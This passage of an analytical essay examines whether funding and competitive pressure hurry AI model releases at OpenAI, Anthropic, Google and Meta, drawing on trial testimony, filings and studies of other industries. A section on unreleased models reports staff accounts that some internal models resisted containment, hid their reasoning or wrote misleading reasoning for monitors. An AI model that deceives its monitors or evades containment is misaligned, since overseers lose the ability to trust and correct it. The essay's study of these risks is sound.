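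OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, eight days after Fable 5.2 and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI's own funding round had been open since September and was going badly. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported the date and the features, but there is no public testimony about why OpenAI chose that week.

The launch material shows that OpenAI was watching Anthropic closely. OpenAI said that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI also charged 20% less for Astra than for its predecessor, the same percentage by which Anthropic had reduced the cost of its new models. These figures suggest the two companies were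 competing for the same customers. But OpenAI could have added the comparison with Fable 5.2 to an announcement it had planned for months, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's launch set the date.

The open funding round is not enough to explain the timing either. OpenAI had a motive to release a strong new model that autumn, since it might have encouraged hesitant investors. If that was the plan, it worked poorly, because people at the company blamed the model's disappointing debut for weak sales. That debut is consistent with a rushed release, but models can also disappoint after long preparation.

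### What witnesses said in court

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued the company, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026 and produced sworn testimony about how OpenAI had handled some earlier models. The testimony about releases mostly concerned the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that was supposed to review models before people outside the company used them.

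Rosie Campbell, a former member of a safety team, testified that Microsoft had made a version of GPT-4 available in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* adds that Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to establish reliable habits before its models became more powerful. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and business partner, but Campbell's reported testimony did not connect the Indian deployment with any investment.

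Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's legal department had decided another model did not need to go before the safety board. The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, because Musk's lawyer made a similar claim about it. Murati was describing her own conversation with Altman, whereas the lawyer's claim is an allegation by one side.

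Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, said that Altman had not told the board about the decision to release ChatGPT. She also testified that the organization had been "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to the Piedmont Exedra. The directors evidently saw such pressure as a danger, but McCauley's reported complaint was that Altman had withheld information, not that investors had demanded a launch.

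Skipping a review can let a company release a model sooner, so this testimony is relevant to the pressure on release dates. But it shows more about what managers did than why. In the reported evidence, no witness explained what would have happened if GPT-4 Turbo or ChatGPT had come out a month later.

The trial was unlikely to resolve that question. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers at the start that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", ABC News reported. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict doesn't establish whether each witness described these releases accurately.

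### Statements by departing staff

Some of the best-known criticism of OpenAI is too general to explain any particular release date. Jan Leike, who helped lead a team working on the control of very capable future AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike did not say who had chosen the launch date or why, though the remark can naturally be read as a comment on GPT-4o because of its timing and its reference to products.

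William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, came closer. In a podcast interview that the Sun Journal article also cites, he said that OpenAI had repeatedly done "rushed and not very solid" safety work to launch products on time. He directly claimed that deadlines harmed safety work, but his claim leaves open whether managers had set those deadlines to satisfy investors, answer a competitor or keep projects moving. It also can't be evidence about the GPT-4o launch, which took place three months after he left.

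In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked companies not to use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from warning regulators and the public about risks. They were concerned that companies would hide problems, which could happen with or without a rushed launch, and the letter does not mention any specific release or funding round.

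Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, objected that September to its plan to remove the cap on investors' returns and end the nonprofit's control. This too was a criticism of financial incentives, but it concerned how a new structure might affect the company later, so it isn't evidence of why OpenAI had released o1 two weeks earlier.

These statements make the specific accounts more believable because they show that several people with different jobs saw commercial goals gaining influence, but they aren't further testimony for the claim about o1. Better witnesses may have had reasons to stay silent. The people who spoke to Kahn and colleagues asked for anonymity because they feared breaking nondisclosure clauses, and the few executives who deal with investors have more to lose by talking. The lack of similar testimony about Anthropic or Google therefore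 doesn't show that their releases were free of pressure.

### Why a nearby funding round proves little

The table sets each release beside the closest rival and funding events, and shows how little testimony there is about the most recent two.

| Release | Effect on testing, according to insiders | Nearby rival event | Nearby funding event | Cause that sources named | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
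| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | Seven to nine days of tests | Google I/O, May 14 | Round closed in October | Google's conference | Tests were sufficient, and only safety and readiness set dates |
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | Staff objected that it was not ready | None named | Round still open on October 1 | Impressing investors (one source) | Evaluations were rigorous |
| o3, April 16, 2025 | Some testers had only days | Competition from Meta, Google and xAI | SoftBank agreement, March 31 | Keeping up with competitors | Automation had made tests faster |
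| GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | No specific claim about safety tests; some staff reportedly wanted time to improve the model | Gemini 3, in November | Disney investment, same day; SoftBank payment, December 26 | Google's progress, in press accounts | Not a response to Gemini 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 9, 2026 | No testimony | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17 | S-1, October 26; first trading, November 19 | None | No claim to answer |
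| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17, 2026 | No testimony | Claude Fable 5.2, November 9 | Round open since September | None | No claim to answer |

Five of the six releases, all but GPT-4o, came within 30 days of a funding event or during an open round. This can easily happen by chance when a company raises money often. Suppose a company has four funding events a year, and the 30 days before and after each one count as a 60-day window. If the windows don't overlap, they cover 240 of the year's 365 days, so about 66% of releases would fall inside one even if the company picked its dates at random.

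At that rate, five or more of six randomly dated releases would fall inside a window about one time in three, and all six would about 8% of the time. These six are also far from a random sample. People discuss a release partly because its date seems suspicious, so the well-known cases will contain more coincidences than a complete list would.

More generally, with n funding events a year and w days counted on each side, the share of randomly dated releases that fall near an event is

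(2 × w × n) ÷ 365,

as long as the windows don't overlap. Narrowing the window to 14 days on each side reduces the share from 66% to 31%. If the funding events themselves fall at random, some 30-day windows will overlap, and together they will cover about 51% of the year on average. Any of these figures is high enough to make a single coincidence unremarkable.

The formula treats a funding event as a single day, but OpenAI's autumn 2026 round stayed open for about three months. Adding 30 days at each end makes the window about five months, or 41% of a year. Frequent releases also make coincidences more common. A company that releases a model every 30 days will always have a release within 15 days of any funding event, whatever its reasons for the timing.

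Suppose that financial pressure would cause 90% of a company's releases to fall inside the 30-day windows, compared with 66% by chance. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that such pressure existed should raise that estimate to only about 58% after seeing one release inside a window, because a release would usually fall inside one anyway.

A closer match in time is stronger evidence, provided the observer doesn't search through too many events to find it. GPT-4o came out one day before Google I/O. If Google holds four major events a year, only about 3% of random dates would fall within a day of one. But if the observer would have counted a match with any of five competitors holding four events each, about 16% of random dates would fall that close to one of the 20 events, assuming they are spread out. The case for GPT-4o is persuasive because several people connected the date with Google,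 and because Murati reportedly refused to move it when the safety teams asked.

By the same standard, the dates and one anonymous source are not enough to show that a funding round hurried the release of o1. Internal schedules from the summer of 2024 could help, especially if they showed OpenAI moving the release to an earlier date as its talks with investors advanced. A second person who heard Altman give that reason would also help.

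## Do companies with more money, or with founders in control, wait longer?

Another way to look for financial pressure is to compare companies that need outside money with companies that don't. If companies release models sooner because they are short of cash, one with a large profitable business should wait longer. A company whose founders can outvote the other shareholders should be able to ignore the pressure if it comes through investors.

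In spring 2025 Google and Meta both had plenty of money and founders in control. Google's parent, Alphabet, had generated about $73 billion of free cash flow in 2024, and Meta about $52 billion. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held slightly more than half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% at Meta. Yet the two companies released models within two weeks of each other, and critics accused both of rushing.

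### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document describing a model's test results and known risks. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had promised to report publicly on its models' risks. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety but considered the release experimental, and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Within days, though, Google opened the model to free users of its chatbot.

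Google published a six-page model card on April 16, which was 22 days after the release. Outside experts complained that it contained little about dangerous abilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

Because the paperwork was late, outsiders could not check Google's test results before the public began using the model. The delay doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests, and publishing results late doesn't make a model more dangerous. Doshi described the faster pace of releases as a deliberate effort to keep up with the rest of the industry, which suggests that Google was responding to competition rather than a need for cash.

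Meta released two models in its Llama 4 family on April 5. The Information had reported that Meta postponed the release at least twice because the models did badly at reasoning and mathematics. Meta is a rich company and it did wait, but to improve the product rather than to make it safer.

Critics of Llama 4 complained about how Meta presented it. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. That version ranked second, but the one developers could download was different. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI work, denied that Meta had trained the models on test questions and said their quality was uneven because Meta had released them as soon as they were ready. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that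 the results had been "fudged a little bit".

This resembles the window dressing that economists expect from entrepreneurs who are about to run out of money, but Meta was in no such danger. A company may want to impress developers, researchers it hopes to hire or its own chief executive. Neither case includes proof that safety tests were shortened, so both are weaker evidence than the testimony about GPT-4o. But they show that a company can hurry, or seem to, even when it has plenty of cash and its founders cannot be outvoted.

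### The contrast weakened in 2026

By October 2026, spending on data centers had pushed both Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, The Next Web reported. For the whole year, Alphabet planned capital spending of up to $205 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune. Comparing them with OpenAI therefore no longer contrasts companies that generate spare cash with one that burns it.

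Google and Meta are still in a much stronger financial position than OpenAI. They have profitable advertising businesses and spend more than the profits on equipment. They could return to positive cash flow by ordering fewer chips, and lenders know this. OpenAI would have an operating loss even if it stopped building. Negative free cash flow therefore makes Google and Meta more interested in quick returns but doesn't put their survival in doubt.

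The change came after the two 2025 cases, so it doesn't affect them. It could in principle allow a better test, because Google in 2026 is more like Google in 2025 than like any other company. If Google's safety documents started to come out later or with less detail as its cash flow fell, financial pressure would be one possible reason. But its competitors also became stronger over the same months, so the comparison would mix the effects of financial and competitive pressure.

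### A company with nothing to release

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) tried to remove commercial pressure altogether. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It planned to build only a safe AI far more capable than people, and to sell nothing until then. The company describes itself on its website as "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Investors gave it $1 billion within three months, and by March 2025 they valued it at $30 billion, though it had about 20 employees and no revenue.

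SSI has kept to its plan, with some changes, and appears to have released no product. In July 2025 Gross left for Meta, which had earlier tried to buy SSI, and Sutskever took over as chief executive. That November Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that SSI might release something earlier than planned, because the work could take a long time and there is value in letting the world see powerful AI. In July 2026 Nvidia agreed to expand SSI's computing capacity about tenfold and planned to invest $5 billion.

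SSI shows that investors will sometimes fund years of research without asking for sales, but it is much weaker evidence that they would do so on the scale of a frontier company. At its 2026 rate, OpenAI burns $1 billion in about eight days, so Nvidia's planned $5 billion would cover about six weeks of OpenAI's spending. If SSI's approach needs as much computing as its competitors', it will have to raise far more money, and it has no customers to help pay. Nobody outside SSI knows whether it has a dangerous model, so it also can't be credited with delaying the release of one.

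### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company that finished a model but chose not to sell it widely. On April 7, 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in its *System Card* (2026) as its most capable model to date, and said it would not make the model generally available. The main reason was that attackers could have used the model for hacking. In tests, it could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

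Instead, Anthropic gave access to organizations that maintain important software, so they could find and fix flaws first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for them. Once the credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (roughly, pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The partners also included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have invested in Anthropic, so the restriction did not keep the model from the companies that mattered most to its finances.

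Anthropic had been cautious inside the company too. Before making an early version widely available to its own staff on February 24, it held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems, the first time it had done this. But it concluded that the overall risk of a catastrophe was low, and according to a footnote in the system card, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's written rules on dangerous models, did not require it to withhold this one. Managers withheld it at their own discretion, so they could release a similar model without breaking the policy.

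On June 9 Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. Anthropic's head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, attributed the timing to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place", according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who saw the April warnings as marketing, since the public got a version of Mythos only two months later. But the release was consistent with Anthropic's statement at the start that its "eventual goal" was to let users safely deploy models of this class, quoted in WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*.

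Dario Amodei said Anthropic delayed Mythos by about four months. He was replying in October to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed nine actions that made Anthropic look like a company racing to win. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reported that Amodei answered with safety decisions of his own, including the delay and the refusal to serve companies under Chinese control. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), Amodei counted from February, when Anthropic had trained a Mythos-class model, to its public release in June.

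That period includes the time any company would need to test and finish a model. Anthropic published its full evaluation on April 7, so a less cautious company might have launched then. On that assumption, caution accounts for nine weeks of the delay, from April 7 to June 9. That is still a long time in a market where OpenAI replaced one model with another within a month in late 2025.

### What waiting cost Anthropic

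Anthropic could afford the delay better than most companies. Its annualized revenue had reached $47 billion by May, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Potential AI Harms and Business Costs* (2026) gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of the year. The second quarter accounted for $11.56 billion of that, so revenue more than doubled from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter while the company kept its best model off the market.

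The lost sales can't be measured directly, but a generous estimate is possible. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third, or $1.8 billion a month. If Fable 5 caused all of this increase and would have had the same effect in April, the nine-week wait cost about $3.7 billion, and a four-month wait would have cost $7.2 billion. The larger figure is about 11% of the $65 billion Anthropic raised in late May, before the public release.

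The delay doesn't seem to have put investors off, either. Anthropic avoided the impression that its model wasn't good enough by publishing the test results. Mythos Preview solved 93.9% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, compared with 80.8% for Anthropic's previous best model, so investors could see that the company was ahead before it sold anything. A company with a merely adequate model could not have reassured investors this way. Holding back may even have helped the fundraising, because it is striking for a company to say that its product is too powerful to sell.

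### Was Anthropic short of chips?

Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, reported in May that some skeptics suspected Anthropic had restricted the model because it could not handle the demand a public launch would bring. Anthropic said the restriction was purely about safety. But its services had become unreliable, and outside analysis suggested that the model's abilities might be less of an advance than Anthropic had implied.

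The timing fits either explanation. Anthropic signed its first computing contract with SpaceX in May and released Fable 5 in June, so both its capacity and its safeguards improved between the two announcements.

Other details suggest that safety was a real motive. A company that is only short of chips can set a high price or a low usage limit and sell access to anyone willing to pay. Anthropic instead chose customers by the software they maintained and limited them to cybersecurity work. Not all independent commentators were skeptical. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, judged that the restriction sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare.

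A chip shortage would still have made the decision easier. If existing customers were already using every chip, a new model could have added revenue only by earning more per chip than older models, so Anthropic would have given up much less than $3.7 billion. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic was willing to delay a model for safety, but weaker evidence of how much revenue it would give up to do so.

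### Who could stop a release at Anthropic?

If managers made the Mythos decision at their own discretion, it matters who can replace or overrule them. Anthropic's founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most questions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the result of their votes, elects directors through another special share.

Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explained how Anthropic's seven directors are chosen. The trust elects three by itself. Shareholders elect three more, which in practice means the founders choose them. The trust nominates the seventh, who could break a tie, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must approve the nominee. Anthropic can therefore say that the trust elects a majority, although the trust can't do so without the founders' consent. Stavros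 Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the trustees can't make everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority of directors if the trustees disagreed with them.

Mowshowitz read the filing similarly. He concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, which would gain control only once enough founders had left. He also thought the trust's members looked better suited to good corporate governance than to judging AI safety.

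The founders' majority makes release decisions depend on what the founders want. Shareholders can't vote them out over a delay or stop a launch they consider dangerous. The same was true of Zuckerberg and Llama 4. Investors still have some influence because they can sell their shares, which lowers the value of employees' shares and makes raising money more expensive. The 50.1% vote can't explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, because the charter describing that vote was still a proposal in the October filing.

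According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether an assessment of a model's risks is adequate. The company needs approval from the board and the trust only if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' AI already poses similar risks. This exception is important because it covers the argument that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to make.

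Sharma suggests that boards ask what would happen to the company's cash if a launch slipped by 90 days. On the generous estimate above, Anthropic would lose about $5.3 billion, or less than 5% of what it received from its IPO and the private share sale. A similar calculation for OpenAI, whose revenue rose by $1.1 billion a month between the second and third quarters of 2026, gives a loss of about $3.3 billion. OpenAI could survive that too, but the loss would equal almost a third of the $11 billion investors had committed to its autumn round.

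### OpenAI's safety committee

On paper, people outside management have more power to stop a release at OpenAI. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even if the company's own risk limits would allow the release. OpenAI accepted these terms in its October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation have to balance its mission against shareholders' financial interests, but the memorandum requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security.

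The two boards were much less separate than these rules suggest. When the restructuring took effect, every member of the company's board also sat on the foundation's. The only foundation director not on the company's board was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attended the company's board meetings as an observer. The foundation also owned about 26% of the company, so a successful funding round would increase the value of the assets it intended to spend on charitable work.

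There seems to be no public case of the committee halting a release. Managers may never have proposed a release it would have refused, or it may have delayed models privately or been reluctant to use its power. The best-documented delay by either company happened at Anthropic, where nobody outside management had a clear right to order it. Formal powers therefore seem to have mattered less so far than what senior managers wanted, though the committee has had its powers in this form only since late 2025.

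### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned investors that it might put safety ahead of sales. Sharma notes that in its S-1 the company reserves the right to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it after an assessment. But Anthropic also says in the filing that its success depends on building the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as quoted by Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

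Anthropic's warnings to investors are unusually severe. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company expects it may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because they have become better at hiding their aims. Anthropic also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. In that situation, a company's own losses are too small to make it careful enough.

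Critics argue that none of this obliges Anthropic to do anything. The experts Ortutay interviewed thought the company had kept wide freedom to decide whether it was benefiting humanity. Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing lists harms to the public only where they could become costs to Anthropic, and that its disclosures about public benefit describe effort rather than results. Mowshowitz thought the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, perhaps to sound more like a normal business.

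The criticism is mostly right, but there are a few legal options. The trustees and the founders' company can enforce the trust agreement. Outside shareholders can do so only if together they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year. At a market value of $1.4 trillion, a tenth of the company would cost about $140 billion, although not every share counts toward the total. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, shareholders in a listed company need only $2 million of stock to sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. But courts give directors wide discretion over how to strike that balance, and members of the public can't sue under this law even if they have been harmed.

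The statements in the S-1 are more useful as protection for a cautious management. An investor who was told in October that Anthropic might withhold a model would find it hard to claim the following spring that a delay was a surprise. This makes it easier for the company to wait, though doing so could have a financial cost. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Even if they did, the offering exceeded the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

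### Models that staff think should stay inside

By late November, whether to hold models back had become a more serious question at Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

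Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell outsiders more limited products built with them.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

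The report gives some reason to doubt that a shortage of cash always overrides caution. OpenAI was struggling to fill a funding round that month and Anthropic had just completed a record IPO, yet both were keeping back models far stronger than those they sold. But even a safe model may be too expensive to run or too unreliable to sell to customers. Both companies had also released new public models earlier in November, so both had something to sell.

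Mills's sources feared that executives would eventually choose profits over safety. Their prediction deserves attention because they know the companies well, but it is not testimony that executives had already done so. Keeping a model internal would remove only some of the commercial pressure. A company could still use the model to write code and do research, gaining on competitors while outsiders knew less about what it was running.

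### Which companies get the best safety ratings?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies' safety practices. In the December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI each a D. No company received better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control.

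| Company | Main sources of money for AI | Who has control | Evidence about waiting | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Advertising and cloud services; negative free cash flow by late 2026 | Two founders hold just over half the votes | Published the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days after release | C |
| Meta | Advertising; negative free cash flow by late 2026 | One founder holds about 61% of the votes | Postponed Llama 4 to improve its quality | D |
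| Anthropic | Investors and customers | Founders hold 50.1% of most votes; a trust elects some directors | Kept Mythos Preview from the public | C+ |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | A nonprofit appoints the directors | Hurried releases, according to insiders; some stronger models held back in 2026 | C+ |
| SSI | Investors | Not public | No product to release | Not graded |

Anthropic and OpenAI, which depended on investors, got better grades in the index than Google and Meta, which had profitable businesses. That is the opposite of what one would expect if money were the main obstacle to safety, although xAI also depended on investors and did no better than Meta. But the grades largely reflect what companies publish and promise, so a company can get credit for a detailed policy even if it gives its testers only a few days. The grades also predate the restriction on Mythos Preview and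 Anthropic's listing.

Of the five companies that received these grades, only Google and Meta could pay for AI mainly from older businesses. Google came third, and Meta tied with xAI for the lowest grade. Even if Google and Meta had ranked highest, that would prove little with so few companies, because a random order would put them in the top two places one time in ten.

The companies also differ in other ways that could affect how quickly they release models, and four or five companies are too few to separate these effects. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to work more carefully, and they looked for investors who would accept unusual terms, so the company's caution may explain its ownership rather than the other way around. Google has a long-established reputation to protect, Meta gives many of its models away, and OpenAI has far more consumers to lose than Anthropic.

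Outsiders also see only some delays. Anthropic announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview, but a company that quietly spends two more months on tests gets no credit, because nobody else knows the model was finished. Companies that use caution to attract customers and staff have the most reason to publicize their delays, so their records will look better even if others wait just as long.

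## What happened in other industries when firms ran short of money or faced deadlines?

Economists who study older industries can compare thousands of firms instead of four or five. Sometimes they can also find an event that raised or lowered some firms' cash for reasons that had little to do with safety or competitors. Most of their results suggest that being short of money makes firms somewhat less careful, but in drug development the firms with plenty of cash showed the worst judgment.

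### Injuries at work

In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched US government records of workplace injuries with the accounts of 2,251 firms from 2002 to 2009. They expected safety to suffer when money was short, because spending on safety pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to demonstrate to investors. Comparing each workplace with itself over time, they found that injuries rose by 5.6% in the year after the parent firm's debt increased by about 22% of its assets, and injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose by 6.5%. Injuries did not predict later borrowing, so the accidents are unlikely to have caused the debt.

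However, firms choose how much to borrow, and their reasons may also affect safety. A fast-growing firm, for example, might borrow money and hire inexperienced workers at the same time. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash some firms had but not others. For each event, they compared workplaces at the affected firms with similar workplaces at other firms.

| Event | Firms affected | Effect on their cash | Estimated change in injuries | Main weakness |
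|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Those with profits abroad | More | 8.7% fewer | Less certain when the comparison is within industries |
| Credit crisis, 2007–2008 | Those with a lot of debt due within a year | Less | 11.9% more | Injuries at the two groups were already on different paths |
| Oil price changes, 2002–2009 | Oil producers that also owned other businesses | More when the price rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 affected workplaces, belonging to 19 firms |

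The percentages are scaled to a large change in annual cash flow, equal to 14.6% of a firm's assets. The actual changes in cash flow were smaller, and the tax holiday and the credit crisis changed injury rates by only about 2% to 4%. The scaled estimate for the crisis may also be too high, since the coefficient quoted in the paper's text implies about 9%.

No single comparison is convincing, but the three events affected largely different firms, so a hidden difference between the affected firms and the others would have to produce the same pattern three times. Filer and Golbe (2003) had found that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw replied that the study's sample was small, and that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule an inspector would notice.

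A rich firm can also have a financial reason to take risks. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) used swings in world commodity prices to study American metal mines. When prices rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially, even though the mines were earning more. Stopping work for safety reasons now cost a mine more in lost sales. But events that only added to a mine's cash flow reduced injuries. The value of producing immediately generally had the stronger effect.

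For an AI company, a new funding round is like the extra cash, and strong demand for a new model is like a high metal price. A company that has just raised billions has less need to rush a release for the money, but it still loses sales every week it waits. The pressure from lost sales does not depend on a rival taking customers, since a mine that produces less when prices are high loses revenue whatever other mines do.

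### When lenders gain control

Loan contracts often contain covenants, which are promises such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. If the borrower breaks one, the lender can usually demand early repayment, and can use that threat to influence how managers run the business. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) presents evidence that injuries and illnesses among ordinary employees increased after lenders intervened, because the lenders pressed for lower costs.

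Earlier research had mostly emphasized the benefits of lenders' oversight. Both findings can be true, since a lender can make a firm more efficient and more dangerous at once. The main difficulty in interpreting the result is that firms break covenants when already in trouble, so some of the injuries might have happened even if lenders had not intervened.

This is the closest parallel to an AI company that misses an investor's condition and needs a waiver, but the investor's requests would probably differ from a lender's. A lender gets no more than full repayment however much a company grows, so it tends to want lower spending. An AI company's shareholders gain from growth and might press for sales instead. Spending cuts could reduce the budget for testing, and pressure for sales could shorten the time for it.

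### Defective products

Workers know something about the dangers of their jobs and can ask for higher pay, but customers often learn about a defect only after buying the product. Product recalls are therefore a closer parallel to the release of a faulty AI model than workplace injuries are. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that firms with more debt or a higher risk of financial distress were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe.

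To get closer to cause and effect, Kini and colleagues used two events that reduced cash flow across whole industries. An industry-wide slump also changes how firms compete, so it is hard to attribute the extra recalls to money alone. They also compared firms by how much debt each had to repay when the financial crisis began. This was a better test because competitors could have very different repayments due. The firms with more to repay again did worse.

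Recalls are an imperfect measure of quality because companies partly decide when to announce them. A firm short of cash has a reason to delay an expensive recall. If many did so, the effect of debt on defects would be larger than the recall figures show. A cautious firm may also recall products that a careless one would leave on sale.

### Airlines near their targets and in bankruptcy

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. A 7.6 percentage point increase in an airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate the following year. At the average rate for the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

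The relationship became stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it isn't just that well-managed airlines are both profitable and safe. But it came mainly from smaller airlines, and large ones showed no clear effect. Accidents were also too rare for precise estimates, at about 1.3 per airline per year, and most were not fatal. Rose's data can't fully separate the effects of money and competition either, because a price war on an airline's main routes would reduce its profits and might also change how it operated.

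Rose found a much stronger relationship in reports of incidents, which are dangerous events that stop short of an accident. At small airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 4% to 8% fewer incidents. At large airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents, perhaps because airlines that care about safety report more of what goes wrong. AI companies present the same problem, since the ones that test most thoroughly also find the most failures to publish.

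Madsen found a different pattern among 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to a Brigham Young University news release. Airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Accidents were therefore most likely when an airline was close to its goal, where a small saving could determine whether it met the goal.

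If the same is true of AI companies, the danger may be greatest when a company is close to closing a funding round or meeting a sales target, because a company that is certain to miss has less to gain from cutting a test short. Madsen did not think that airline managers consciously decided to spend less on safety to reach a target. If that is right, pressure can affect decisions without anyone recording or noticing it, and the scarcity of testimony from AI companies would be less reassuring than it seems.

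In the airline industry, too, financial distress and formal bankruptcy can have opposite effects on service. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), as summarized by Cohn and Wardlaw, found that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals. But Ciliberto and Schenone (2010), in *Are the Bankrupt Skies the Friendliest?*, found that delays and cancellations became less frequent while an airline was in bankruptcy, then returned to their earlier level when it emerged. Airlines also used bankruptcy to make their fleets permanently younger.

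A likely reason is that American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court holds off its creditors. An airline in distress has to save cash for its next payment, and bankruptcy temporarily relieves that pressure. Airlines may also fly fewer routes in bankruptcy, which would make it easier to be punctual. Delays and lost bags are poor measures of safety, however, because passengers notice them immediately and can choose another airline.

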